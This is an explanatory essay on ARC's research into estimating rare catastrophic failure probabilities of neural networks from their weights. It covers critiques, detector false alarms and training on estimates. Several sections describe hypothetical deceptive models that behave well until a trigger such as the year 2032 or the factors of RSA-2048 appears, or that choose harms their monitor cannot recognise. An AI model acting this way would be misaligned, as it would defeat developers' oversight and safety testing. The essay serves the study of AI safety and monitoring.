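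An explanation that nobody can find would be useless. A second version of the principle is therefore that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that produces the explanation in about the same time. Training a model and explaining it might then take twice as much computation as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

The argument for the principle is that sampling doesn't use the model's structure, and knowing that structure should never make an estimate worse. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and a simple analysis gives an average output of 50%, but the true average is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can try all 1,024 settings of those bits and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512 settings,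 it can assume an average of 50% for the rest, which gives a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Knowing the structure gives only a modest advantage at this smaller budget, which is why the principle is limited to matching sampling in general.

### Why matching sampling isn't enough for rare events

For rare events, sampling is a very easy baseline to beat. If an event has probability p, sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always gives zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. With ten thousand runs and a probability of one in a million, sampling has a root-mean-square error of about ten in a million, compared with one in a million for always giving zero.

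*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that opens on a single combination. Guessing that the lock never opens takes no work and gives a tiny squared error. Guessing that a catastrophe never happens would likewise meet the principle's error requirement for any catastrophe too rare to appear in N runs, but the guess would be useless.

ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every model to do far better than sampling on highly structured models, such as trained networks, though the principle doesn't guarantee this. For example, if analysis showed that a catastrophe requires several independent conditions, the estimator could multiply their probabilities. But this advantage would come entirely from knowing that the conditions are independent, and the principle doesn't guarantee a small relative error when they aren't.

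### Results on random problems

ARC began with problems that involve no training, so that the estimator would need no explanation. The simplest is to estimate how often all k outputs of a network with one layer of random weights are positive when its inputs are Gaussian. Averaged over the random weights, this probability is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a billion for 30 outputs.

The method handles the outputs one at a time. It starts with a function that equals 1 for every input, and multiplies it by a function that is 1 if the first output is positive and 0 if it isn't. The product is too complicated to keep, so the method replaces it with the closest polynomial of low degree, then repeats this for the next output. After the last output, it computes the final polynomial's average exactly.

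In Hilton's early results, the method's error fell slightly faster than the error from sampling as the budget grew. He cautioned that the comparison counted one term of the polynomial as one sample, although a term takes more computation. Given enough computation, the method would therefore be more accurate than sampling, but the plot couldn't show how much it would need.

The same approach estimates the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), its methods roughly match or beat sampling on both problems, apart from logarithmic factors. They are further behind sampling on the permanent of a random grid of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to pick a one from every row so that no two are in the same column. These results concern squared error, so they don't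 show that the estimates are close in relative terms when a probability is too small to sample.

### Results on random networks with several layers

Wu and colleagues obtained the strongest result so far with their cumulant method. They used it in the rare-event experiment and also to estimate the average output of random networks. They tested networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and up to 256 activations per layer, and established the ground truth with about 17 billion samples.

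They measured computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a network performs. In networks with 256 activations per layer, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so sampling would need about 1,000 times the computation to match the method on the two-layer networks.

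Wu and colleagues also proved that the method is more efficient than sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough. With n activations per layer, it needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same error, provided that the error is small enough. The proof covers average error over random weights and assumes a polynomial activation function instead of the ReLU, although they believe it extends to other functions.

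The method's main weakness is that it becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error relative to the output's variance grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order tracked. Under that conjecture, doubling the depth at K = 4 could raise the error sixteenfold.

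The savings are also theoretical for now. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the method often has a longer running time than sampling because nobody has optimised the code. Wu and colleagues expect optimisation to fix this.

The rare-event experiment is more relevant to catastrophes than any of these averages. It used 205 random networks, grouped by the true probability that an output passed the threshold. Within each group, Wu and colleagues divided the typical error by the typical probability, so an estimator that always gave zero would score 100%. A score below 30% at a probability of one in 570,000 means that the estimates contain information about the rare event. The score is an average over networks, so the relative error could be much larger on a few of them.

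| What ARC estimated | Computation | Accuracy compared with sampling | Rare events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that all outputs of a random one-layer network are positive | Similar to sampling | Roughly equal or better | Includes small probabilities, but scored by squared error |
| Share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula | Similar to sampling | Roughly equal or better | Includes small probabilities, but scored by squared error |
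| Permanent of a random grid of zeros and ones | Similar to sampling | Worse | No |
| Average output, 2 hidden layers | Equal | Squared error about 1,000 times lower | No |
| Average output, 4 hidden layers | Equal | Squared error 10 to 100 times lower | No |
| Average output, 8 hidden layers | Equal | Worse when tracking fourth-order cumulants | No |
| Chance of passing a threshold after 3 ReLU layers | Equal to 5,695 runs | Error below 30% at one in 570,000, where sampling does worse than guessing zero | Yes |

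### Why trained networks are harder

All the networks in these results had random weights, which keep the activations close to Gaussian. ARC expects that in a trained network, particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important. There are far too many possible departures to track them all, so the estimator would need information about which ones matter, updated at each step of training.

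ARC compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be updating the advice after a training step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made its first serious attempt at a trained network with one that had just two layers, of which only the second was trained. The hidden layer was very wide. By late 2025, ARC believed it could learn the necessary advice alongside the training. To turn that advice into an estimate, ARC had to sum an infinite series, which it could do only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. In the 2026 overview, the ARC researcher writes that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving structure. He adds that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

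The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since invited outsiders to work on the problem, offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that estimating trained networks is the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and that existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

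### Matolcsi's doubt

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that the programme can ever work for a real model. He explains why in a series of posts that ARC pointed readers to on its website. He asks how likely ChatGPT is to write a reply of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you" when the prompt is ten words picked at random from an English dictionary.

Matolcsi thinks this probability can't be estimated reliably. There are a great many unlikely ways a reply could drift into a story that ends with those words, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

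Sampling can partly solve this problem, because a language model gives a probability for every possible continuation. A tester could generate ordinary replies and, at each point where adding the five-word threat would make the reply at least 100 words long, compute the probability that the model would write the threat next and then stop. Adding up these probabilities for each reply and averaging the totals over many replies gives an estimate that is right on average, even if no reply contains the threat.

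Like importance sampling, though, this estimate can miss a way the failure can happen. If most of the probability of failure came from the one in ten million replies that turn into a murderer's monologue, a test with ten thousand replies would almost certainly contain no such monologue. A mechanistic method would have to determine from the weights that these monologues exist and how they end, and nothing in ARC's results comes close to that.

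ARC usually replies that nobody needs a precise answer to such questions. It argues that avoiding a catastrophe only requires an estimate of the probability as accurate as the model's own, which might not be very accurate. This is the weaker standard from the 3-SAT example. Matolcsi's second objection is that he can't tell what this standard means.

On one reading, the model's "knowledge" includes any probability that training built into its weights, whether or not the model could report it. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand this idea and says he still can't explain what it would mean for the threat example.

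On the other reading, which is clearer, a deceptive model that is waiting for a signal must have some idea of how likely the signal is, and a developer would like to know that likelihood too. Matolcsi sees this as the old problem of finding out what a model believes when it is hiding it. The belief would be in the model's activations when it makes its plan, and he doesn't see how passing a distribution of inputs through the network would help find it there.

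The matching sampling principle, most of which ARC developed after Matolcsi wrote, partly answers the second objection. It replaces "what the model knows" with limits on computation and error that anyone can check, and it specifies how much time an explaining algorithm may take. But "mechanistic" is still undefined, and the limit on error constrains the estimate very little when the event is too rare to sample.

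The results also weaken one of his reasons for pessimism. When he wrote, ARC's evidence on rare events consisted of a method that performed worse than importance sampling and a mathematical result in a toy setting. The experiment on random networks has now shown that a calculation from the weights can estimate a probability far too small for sampling to estimate with the same computation. It gives little evidence about ChatGPT, whose rare behaviour depends on structure learned in training. A better test would use a trained network small enough for the true probability to be found by brute force, and ARC has not yet published such a result.

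An estimate that only has to match the model's knowledge might miss many of the failures that developers worry about, even if the method fully succeeds. Matolcsi expects that a model usually doesn't know, in any sense, how often its users will happen to provoke it into some random misbehaviour. If so, the estimate could be almost useless for accidental failures, however well it worked for deliberate ones.

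## Choosing the input distribution and the test for catastrophe

The value of Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] depends on the input distribution D and the catastrophe detector C, both of which the developer has to supply. Even a developer who could calculate it exactly for any trained model would misjudge the danger if D left out the inputs on which the model will fail, or if C flagged the wrong outputs.

### Correlations in real inputs

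Hilton hopes a method could find, for example, three neurons inside a model that each detect a different property of the input. The model in his example does something terrible only if all three neurons fire at once. Once a method has found this structure, the developer needs to know how often the three properties occur in the same prompt.

Suppose each of the three properties occurs in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in (2/10,000)³ of prompts, or 8 in a trillion, and a billion queries would produce 0.008 failures on average. If they always occur together, they coincide in 2 of every 10,000 prompts, 25 million times as often, and the average rises to 200,000 failures.

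The sample only partly shows how often the properties occur together. If the same two prompts have all three properties, the developer has already found the failure. If six different prompts have one property each, the properties don't always occur together, but they may still do so far more often than by chance. Suppose a tenth of the prompts with any one property also have the other two. The joint rate is then 2 in 100,000, which is 2.5 million times the estimate that assumes independence, and a sample of 10,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no prompt with all three.

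The model's weights determine what the model does when the properties coincide, but the users determine how often that happens. Two companies could deploy identical copies of the model and have failure rates that differ by a factor of millions. Training may have stored some of the correlations between these properties in the weights, and ARC wants to use any that are there, but the developer has to learn the rest from the inputs.

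Measuring how often the three properties occur together can be much easier than testing the model. If a simple program can recognise the properties, the developer can count how many of a billion logged prompts have all three, without running the model or the detector. A billion prompts would be enough to measure a joint rate of 2 in 100,000 very precisely, but would probably contain no examples if the rate were 8 in a trillion.

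### Measuring the inputs and calculating the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues in its 2026 overview that it is safe to measure the inputs by sampling, although this seems to conflict with its rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones. ARC accepts that nobody can deduce from a model how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. Its reason for trusting samples here is that training has optimised the model to look good, and perhaps to fool its developers, while nobody has optimised the world in this way. The exception is data poisoning, where an attacker plants misleading examples in the data.

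In the overview's simplest example, each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. The developer estimates the centre from samples, then calculates the model's average output for that curve.

When failures are rare, estimating the input distribution and calculating the failure rate from it can take far fewer samples than testing the model directly. Suppose the inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and the model fails on any number above 5. The true failure rate is then 2.9 in 10 million. Ten thousand sampled inputs give the mean to within about 0.01, and therefore the failure rate to within about 5%. Running the model on sampled inputs and counting failures would take 1.3 billion runs to reach the same precision.

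The saving depends on the inputs following a bell curve. Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from a different group of users, whose numbers centre on 5. Half of these inputs cause a failure, so the true rate is about 175 times the estimate. But the extra group moves the overall average by only 0.0005, far too little to notice in a sample of this size.

ARC says it has spent very little time on real input distributions, though it now has a set of well-defined technical questions about them and previously had no approach. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 statement, ARC's executive director lists handling models trained on real-world data among its most ambitious goals. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving those goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

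ARC has thought more about the difficulty of deciding which facts a method may take from data without explaining them. Any method has to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if it could also take as given that the model always behaves well when asked to, it would assume away the danger it was meant to detect.

Matolcsi raised this problem in his post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, and a researcher who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC expected to treat some purely logical facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, as unexplained regularities. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take only facts about the data as given.

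The reply adds that the method should prefer simple facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The rule is sensible, but ARC has not yet tested it. The reply says testing would be quick once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, but ARC can't yet do this for trained networks.

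A generative model offers another way to define realistic inputs. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the generator and the tested model as a single system that starts from random noise. The generator turns the noise into a prompt and the tested model responds, so a method that needs simple random inputs can still handle realistic text.

However, the answer is then exact only for the generator's prompts. If the three properties coincide in one in a billion of the generator's prompts but in one in 100,000 of real users' prompts, an exact calculation will give a probability 10,000 times too low for real users. Matolcsi points out in the same discussion that the generator also had to learn from real data, so the problem of explaining what a network learned from data comes back in the generator.

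### Widening the distribution

A perfect model of today's prompts could still miss inputs that lead to catastrophe, because users and circumstances change, and rewording a question can raise the risk by orders of magnitude. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests estimating the failure rate on a wider distribution that gives some probability to catastrophic inputs that are rare or absent in the training data.

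A simple inequality shows when this helps. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in actual use and q(x) its probability under the wider distribution. Suppose that no input is more than K times as likely in use as it is under q. Then

failure rate in use = Σ p(x) ≤ K × Σ q(x) = K × failure rate under q,

where both sums run over the inputs that cause the failure. If K is 1,000 and the rate under q is one in 10 billion, the rate in use is at most one in 10 million. In practice nobody knows K, since that would require knowing how likely every input is in use, but the formula shows that a wider distribution is only as good as its coverage of the inputs people will actually send.

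One of ARC's two proposals is to add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, the distribution becomes uniform over all inputs and so includes every catastrophic one. But nearly all of these inputs are nonsense, and any catastrophic ones may look nothing like what users would send.

Suppose the noise replaces each token, 1% of the time, with a random one from a vocabulary of 50,000. If a trigger consists of five particular tokens at five particular positions, the noise turns an ordinary prompt into a triggering one with probability (0.01/50,000)⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁴. If one real user in a million sends the trigger, K must be at least 3 × 10²⁷, so the inequality is useful only if the estimate is extremely small.

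ARC's other proposal starts from a red team, the people or programs that try to make a model fail. The red team might use another AI system to modify training prompts or write new ones. Any such procedure turns random choices into prompts, so it defines a distribution over prompts, and a method could estimate the probability that each attempt will succeed. If that probability is one in 10 million, the red team will almost certainly find no failures in 10,000 attempts, but a good enough estimation method would still detect the risk.

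A red team's prompts are far more realistic than random noise, and more of them probe weaknesses the team has thought of. But the estimate measures how often the red team would succeed, which may have little to do with how often users would cause the same failure. It also depends on the red team's skill, so a low estimate could mean either that the model is safe or that the attackers were unimaginative. If people take part in the procedure, the developer would have to replace them with an AI model before calculating the probability, because a calculation can't include people. The calculation would then have to cover that model as well as the one under test.

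### A trigger set for 2032

Hilton's toy model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. If testers write a newspaper from 2032 and guess who is president, the model may treat the name as implausible and continue to behave well. A wider input distribution could include many possible names, some of which the model might treat as plausible.

Hilton suggests randomising the details that the testers don't know. Suppose the model checks three of them, and each random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. All three will then pass in one prompt out of a billion. The choices only have to pass the model's checks, so they don't have to match what really happens in 2032. Plain sampling would probably find no failures even in 100 million prompts, but a method that identifies the three checks could multiply their probabilities. A model without the trigger should get a much lower estimate.

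The estimate would be a valuable warning, but a very poor forecast of how often the model will fail. When 2032 arrives, nearly every prompt will contain convincing evidence of the date, and the failure rate will rise from one in a billion to almost 100%. A developer who took the estimate to mean one failure per billion uses would then be wrong by a factor of nearly a billion.

The alarm works only if the testers vary every detail the model checks. If the model also checks a fourth detail, and the testers always set that detail to a value that shows the model it is being tested, the probability of a failure is zero however much they vary the other three.

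A critique of ARC's programme, *Where did D go*, compares this with a trojan, a piece of malicious code whose author knows something about the deployment environment that the defender doesn't. For example, sensors might report four significant figures in deployment but only three in testing, so code triggered by a fourth figure would never run during tests. The trigger could also be a slower connection to data centres in the eastern United States than most test servers have, or a secret signal from the attacker.

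*Where did D go* objects that every result ARC has reported fixes the input distribution before the estimator runs, while ARC's motivation involves an attacker who chooses inputs. This describes the results accurately, including the partial ones for a two-layer network with a trained second layer. But the critique misreads one of ARC's footnotes as an admission that no estimator can handle a secret signal. In that footnote, ARC makes the narrower point that a single explanation of a model can't make an estimator accurate in every possible context, because a context could contain an arbitrary program for the model to run.

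### A trigger that waits for a factorisation

Randomising details does not help against every trigger. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has been able to find. Anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. A deceptive model could therefore behave perfectly until it reads the correct factors, and then act on its hidden aims. It might expect the factors to become widely known once people have enough computing power to find them.

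The testers could put random primes of the right size into their prompts. There are about 10³⁰⁵ such primes, so each prompt would have roughly a one in 10³⁰⁵ chance of containing a factor of RSA-2048. Adding noise, hiring a better red team or running a larger test would make no practical difference. If the testers could write prompts with any appreciable probability of containing a factor, they could factor RSA-2048 by sampling prompts and checking the numbers in them.

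Even an exact estimate of a probability as small as 10⁻³⁰⁵ would be useless, because any slight error in the calculation, or any harmless output that the detector wrongly flags, would contribute vastly more than that. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another ARC researcher says that one of the objections that worry him most is that small estimates would be "lost in the noise".

Testers may be able to get around this if they know which puzzle's solution triggers the failure. They could define D as the set of prompts containing two whole numbers above 1 whose product is RSA-2048. This definition is precise because only one pair of numbers qualifies, though nobody can produce an example. The model's check always passes on these prompts, so the failure rate under D is 100%.

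The Alignment Research Center says its scheme needs to allow distributions like this, from which nobody can feasibly sample. Hilton gives a similar example, the inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros, and suggests that a method might work from the description alone. None of the methods tested so far accepts a distribution in this form. A method that did would have to work out what the model does after a successful check without seeing an input that passes the check.

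The testers would still have to guess the trigger, and a model could use any of an endless number of puzzles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that neither of its widened distributions would expose every deceptive model. It suggests that a model might rely on a prediction about the future "based on arcane sociological principles" instead of a cryptographic puzzle. ARC has no method yet for dealing with such cases, but it hopes to understand future inputs as well as the AI system does, so that the estimate includes any information the model has about a good opportunity to come.

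Searching for the dangerous mechanism, regardless of how often it would run, might work better here. *Where did D go* describes a line of code that would delete a directory but can never run, because its condition is always false. Many programmers would still refuse to approve the line, since a later change to the program might activate it. Similarly, it would be alarming to find a comparison with RSA-2048 that leads to a separate set of behaviours, however low the probability of triggering them.

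### False alarms

The detector also has to be good enough. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine each action the stronger one proposes. The weaker system could have more time to think, and it could question the stronger one about each part of its plan and run experiments to check the answers. It could also flag anything it doesn't understand, which would catch more catastrophes but cause more false alarms.

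Suppose the true rate of catastrophe is one in 10 million, and the detector catches every catastrophe but also flags one harmless output in 10,000. In 10 million runs, it will flag about one catastrophe and 1,000 harmless outputs. A perfect estimate of Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] is therefore about one in 10,000, a thousand times the true rate of catastrophe. A better estimation method won't help, because the estimate is already correct for the event as defined, which is the detector flagging an output.

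If the developer knows the detector's error rates, there is a standard correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let s be the share of catastrophes that the detector catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true rate is p, the detector flags a share

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

of all outputs. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

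In the example, s is 1, f is 0.0001 and r is 0.0001001, so the formula gives the true rate of one in 10 million.

The correction stops working if f is even slightly wrong. If the developer's figure for f is 1% too low, the corrected rate is 11 in 10 million, which is 11 times the true rate. If the figure is 1% too high, the corrected rate is negative. This happens because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a 1% error in either is much larger than the difference between them.

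To estimate p to within 50%, the developer would need to know f to within about 0.05%. That takes about 4 million false alarms, which means running the detector on about 40 billion outputs already known to be harmless. Estimating r by sampling would take another 40 billion runs of the model. With a perfect detector, 40 million runs would give the same precision.

The developer would also need a way to confirm that those 40 billion outputs were harmless, and that method would have to be much more reliable than the detector. The outputs would have to come from the same model and input distribution, because a detector that rarely flags refusals may often flag legitimate advice about chemistry.

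False alarms matter much less when someone can check the flagged outputs. In the 10 million runs above, reviewers could read all 1,001 flagged outputs and find the one real catastrophe, if they can recognise it. This works for plain sampling, and for importance sampling if the reviewers remove the false alarms before adding up the weights. Methods that estimate the probability from activations produce only a number, so there are no outputs to review. These methods are meant for the rarest failures, and they most need a detector with almost no false alarms.

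A second detector could reduce false alarms. If each detector flags one harmless output in 10,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only one harmless output in 100 million. But if the second detector also flags 1% of the harmless outputs that the first one flags, both will flag one in a million, which is still ten times the true rate. Two detectors built from similar AI models would probably share many mistakes, like the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs.

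### How often AI judges raise false alarms

People usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If the judge flags none of 1,000 responses that people labelled harmless, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on its false-alarm rate. That bound is low enough for measuring a failure rate of 20%, but too high for measuring a rate of 1 in 10 million, which is 30,000 times smaller than the bound.

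The results of Angell and colleagues give a tighter but indirect bound on their judge's false-alarm rate. If the judge had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 answers, with the errors spread evenly across requests, it would have flagged at least one of 10,000 answers for about 63% of the harmful requests. For Olmo-3-7B, it did so for only 17.9%. Even if every flag was a mistake, an evenly spread false-alarm rate can't have been much above 2 in 100,000.

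That false-positive rate is very low for an automatic judge, but it is still 200 times a true failure rate of one in 10 million. The test was also easy, because Olmo-3-7B refused almost every time and a plain refusal is hard to mistake for harmful advice. The rate could be much higher for answers that discuss a dangerous subject legitimately. The calculation also does not measure how many harmful answers the judge missed.

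Even much rarer mistakes by the judge could affect the smallest published estimates. Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's risk on one request at 5 in a trillion. If their judge wrongly flags even one in a billion of Phi-4's ordinary refusals, the probability that it flags an answer is at least 200 times that estimate. A sample of 1,000 steered answers would almost certainly include none of the wrongly flagged refusals, so the estimate may be closer to the true risk than to the probability of a flag, which it was meant to measure.

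False alarms can also distort the ground truth used to compare methods. Pernice and Aranguri's test ran each request 100,000 times. With that many runs, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 100,000 would put about 63% of the perfectly safe requests in the group with known failures.

### Catastrophes that the detector misses

A detector that misses most catastrophes can still be useful. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes catastrophes the detector has a small chance of catching from those it has no chance of catching. The table compares a deceptive model that acts catastrophically once in 10 million runs with a harmless one that never does.

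| Detector | Flags per billion runs, deceptive model | Flags per billion runs, harmless model | Can the estimate tell them apart? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Catches 1% of catastrophes, no false alarms | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Catches every catastrophe, flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs | 100,100 | 100,000 | Only with extreme precision |
| Catches none of the catastrophes this model causes | 0 | 0 | No |

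If the detector catches 1% of catastrophes, the estimate for the deceptive model is a hundred times too low but still far above the estimate for the harmless model, which is all that ARC needs. ARC gives the example of a thief who tampers with the cameras guarding a diamond. Even a skilled thief might get caught once in a trillion attempts, so a method that could estimate such small probabilities would distinguish a vault that permits tampering from one that prevents it.

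In the last row of the table, the estimate is zero however often the model acts catastrophically. A model much more capable than its detector could cause this deliberately by choosing only harmful actions it knows the detector can't recognise. Testing the detector beforehand might not reveal the problem, because the detector could catch 95 of 100 catastrophes that the testers invented and still catch none that the model would choose. Applying the correction with s = 0.95 would then give false confidence.

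False alarms can also hide a deceptive model. Some harmless actions might look catastrophic to the detector, and some inputs might lead even a harmless model to propose them. ARC compares these false alarms to the altered pictures that make an image classifier give the wrong label. If they happen more often than a deceptive model proposes a catastrophic action, the estimates can't distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one.

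Giving the detector more time to reason should reduce both kinds of mistake, but it makes the calculation harder. A layer-by-layer calculation has to pass through the detector as well as the model. A detector that writes out its reasoning runs its network once for every token, and each choice of token is an abrupt step that a smooth approximation handles badly. A comment in *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?* suggests a big gap between estimating rare events for a single pass through a network and for a long chain of reasoning. It adds that if developers train a model to lower its estimated risk, both the detector and the estimation method have to withstand that pressure. Experiments the detector runs in the outside world would be harder still to include in a calculation.

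### Looking for the wrong kind of reassurance

ARC has not prioritized building better detectors, because it thinks the estimation methods are more likely to fail than the search for a useful definition of catastrophe. If a model can fool the detector, ARC plans to use mechanistic anomaly detection, which would identify whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because the model chose it to look that way.

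The Alignment Research Center would begin with a detector robust enough that a model could fool it only by deliberately trying. It would then build an explanation of why the detector normally stays silent on the training inputs. A second detector, A, would fire whenever C stays silent for a different reason. The developer would estimate the probability that at least one of them fires,

Pr[max(C(M(x)), A(x)) = 1],

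which would include catastrophes that C misses, provided that A recognises the deception behind them.

A would bring false alarms of its own, because a new kind of request could give C an unusual but innocent reason to stay silent. The ARC researcher who worries about small estimates getting lost in the noise also lists false alarms from anomaly detection as a concern. The plan is also much less developed than the estimation methods. ARC's 2026 overview says that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and its author writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work.

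## Using the estimate in training and in deployment decisions

A developer can use an estimated failure probability as a training signal or as evidence about whether a model is safe to release. In training, the estimate is what Matolcsi calls "a number you can make go down". It can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still be useful, as long as the changes that lower it also lower the real risk. In a release decision, the estimate itself has to be accurate, because if it is a thousand times too low, a developer who expects one failure could get a thousand.

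### Training on failures that a search has found

Wu and Hilton point out that if an estimate varies smoothly with the model's weights, a developer can lower it by gradient descent, the usual training procedure. The effect depends on where the estimate comes from.

Take a fixed query, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives response y. The query risk P is the sum of p(y) over all harmful responses. Its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises P fastest, is

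∇P = Σ p(y) × ∇ln p(y), summed over harmful y.

Importance sampling estimates this sum by drawing n responses from a proposal q and averaging [p(y)/q(y)] × ∇ln p(y) over them, counting harmless responses as zero. Each harmful response in the sample therefore moves the weights towards making that response less likely. If the sample contains none, the estimated gradient is zero. The same is true when the search is over inputs. Wu and Hilton conclude that lowering an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training.

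An estimate from activations can give a training signal even when nobody has observed a failure. In the earlier bell-curve example, the gap between the logits had mean −6 and standard deviation 1, which gave an estimate of one in a billion. The mean and standard deviation both depend smoothly on the weights. If training moves the mean to −7, the estimate falls to about one in a trillion.

### An experiment in suppressing rare outputs

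No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on an estimate from its activations. The closest work comes from importance sampling, where Zhao and colleagues tested a training method called RePULSe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model writes that response, which becomes rarer as training succeeds.

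RePULSe trains a second model alongside the first to produce low-reward responses. It reweights these responses towards a distribution proportional to p(y) × exp(−βr(y)), where p(y) is the first model's probability of response y, r(y) is the reward, and β sets how much extra weight low-reward responses get. It then lowers the first model's probability of producing those responses, while the usual training continues.

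The method never calculates the failure probability P, but its extra push is closely related to the gradient of ln P. If the reweighted samples were exact, the push would follow the gradient of the logarithm of the average of exp(−βr) over the model's responses. If exp(−βr) were also replaced with a cut-off that counted only responses below a certain reward, the push would follow the gradient of ln P. The logarithm matters because the gradient of P shrinks along with P. When P is one in a billion, its gradient is a billion times smaller than that of ln P, and the rest of the training would swamp it.

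The first test used DistilGPT2, a small language model, and the prompt "This man is a". Responses had at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability that a response would contain a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

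They then trained two larger models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the share of very bad responses, even though it made only half as many updates to the main model to compensate for its extra sampling. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated prompt endings, though that test used only ten prompts.

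These results cover only probabilities that plain sampling can measure. Each evaluation used 50,000 responses for SmolLM and 10,000 for Llama, so even if an evaluation found no bad outputs, the 95% upper bound would be 6 in 100,000 for SmolLM and 3 in 10,000 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues also expect the method to have more trouble when a model starts out with few bad outputs, as it would for a rare catastrophe, because the second model then has little to learn from. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* trains its proposal without examples of the event, which might help, but it needs a smooth score that rises as the event gets closer.

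### An attacker who supplies distributions

In the version of relaxed adversarial training Matolcsi describes, the attacker looks for an input distribution on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is relatively high. The developer then trains the model to lower the estimate on that distribution, and the attacker looks for another. Relaxed adversarial training doesn't require the attacker to find an input on which the model fails.

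The Alignment Research Center gives a simple version in which every distribution is Gaussian. The attacker chooses the mean and covariance that maximise the estimated probability, and training changes the model's weights to minimise it. If the attacker could supply only a finite list of inputs, the developer could run the model on all of them and get the exact failure rate. That rate would be zero unless the list contained a failing input, so the loop would be ordinary adversarial training.

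The estimate can also guide the attacker before anyone has found a failure. In Hilton's example of a model that waits for 2032, randomly chosen details pass all three of the model's checks in one prompt out of a billion. If the attacker gets better at generating the first detail, so that this detail passes one time in ten instead of one in a thousand, a good estimate rises to one in 10 million. Ten thousand runs would probably show no failures before or after the change, but the attacker knows from the estimate that the change was an improvement.

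Latent adversarial training also avoids the search for a failing input. Its attacker changes the model's activations directly until the model misbehaves, and training then makes the model behave well despite the change. Wu and Hilton note that this can work even when failing inputs are hard to find.

| Method | What the attacker looks for | What training reduces | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
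| Ordinary adversarial training | An input that causes a failure | Failures on that input | No signal if the search finds nothing |
| Latent adversarial training | A change to the activations that causes a failure | Failures under that change | Perhaps no input could produce those activations |
| Relaxed adversarial training with estimates | A distribution with a high estimated failure probability | The estimate | The estimate can fall while the risk stays the same |

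Latent adversarial training neither requires nor produces a probability estimate. A developer who has made a model robust to activation changes up to a certain size still doesn't know how often real inputs cause larger ones.

Matolcsi thinks training on estimates is promising, and that researchers could usefully test it with far simpler tools than ARC has in mind. He doubts ARC's more ambitious version partly because the attacker's task may be very hard. The attacker has to describe a complicated distribution in which every prompt looks realistic, and guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in it without being able to point to an example.

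### Lowering the estimate without lowering the risk

Matolcsi also worries about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the estimate, and some of them may exploit the estimator's errors, even if the model doesn't intend this.

In the bell-curve example, a phrase that occurs in one input in a million and always produces the target token will probably be missing from a batch of 65,536 runs. Training on a batch without the phrase can push the estimate down to one in a trillion while leaving the model's response to the phrase unchanged. The true failure rate is still one in a million, nearly a million times the estimate.

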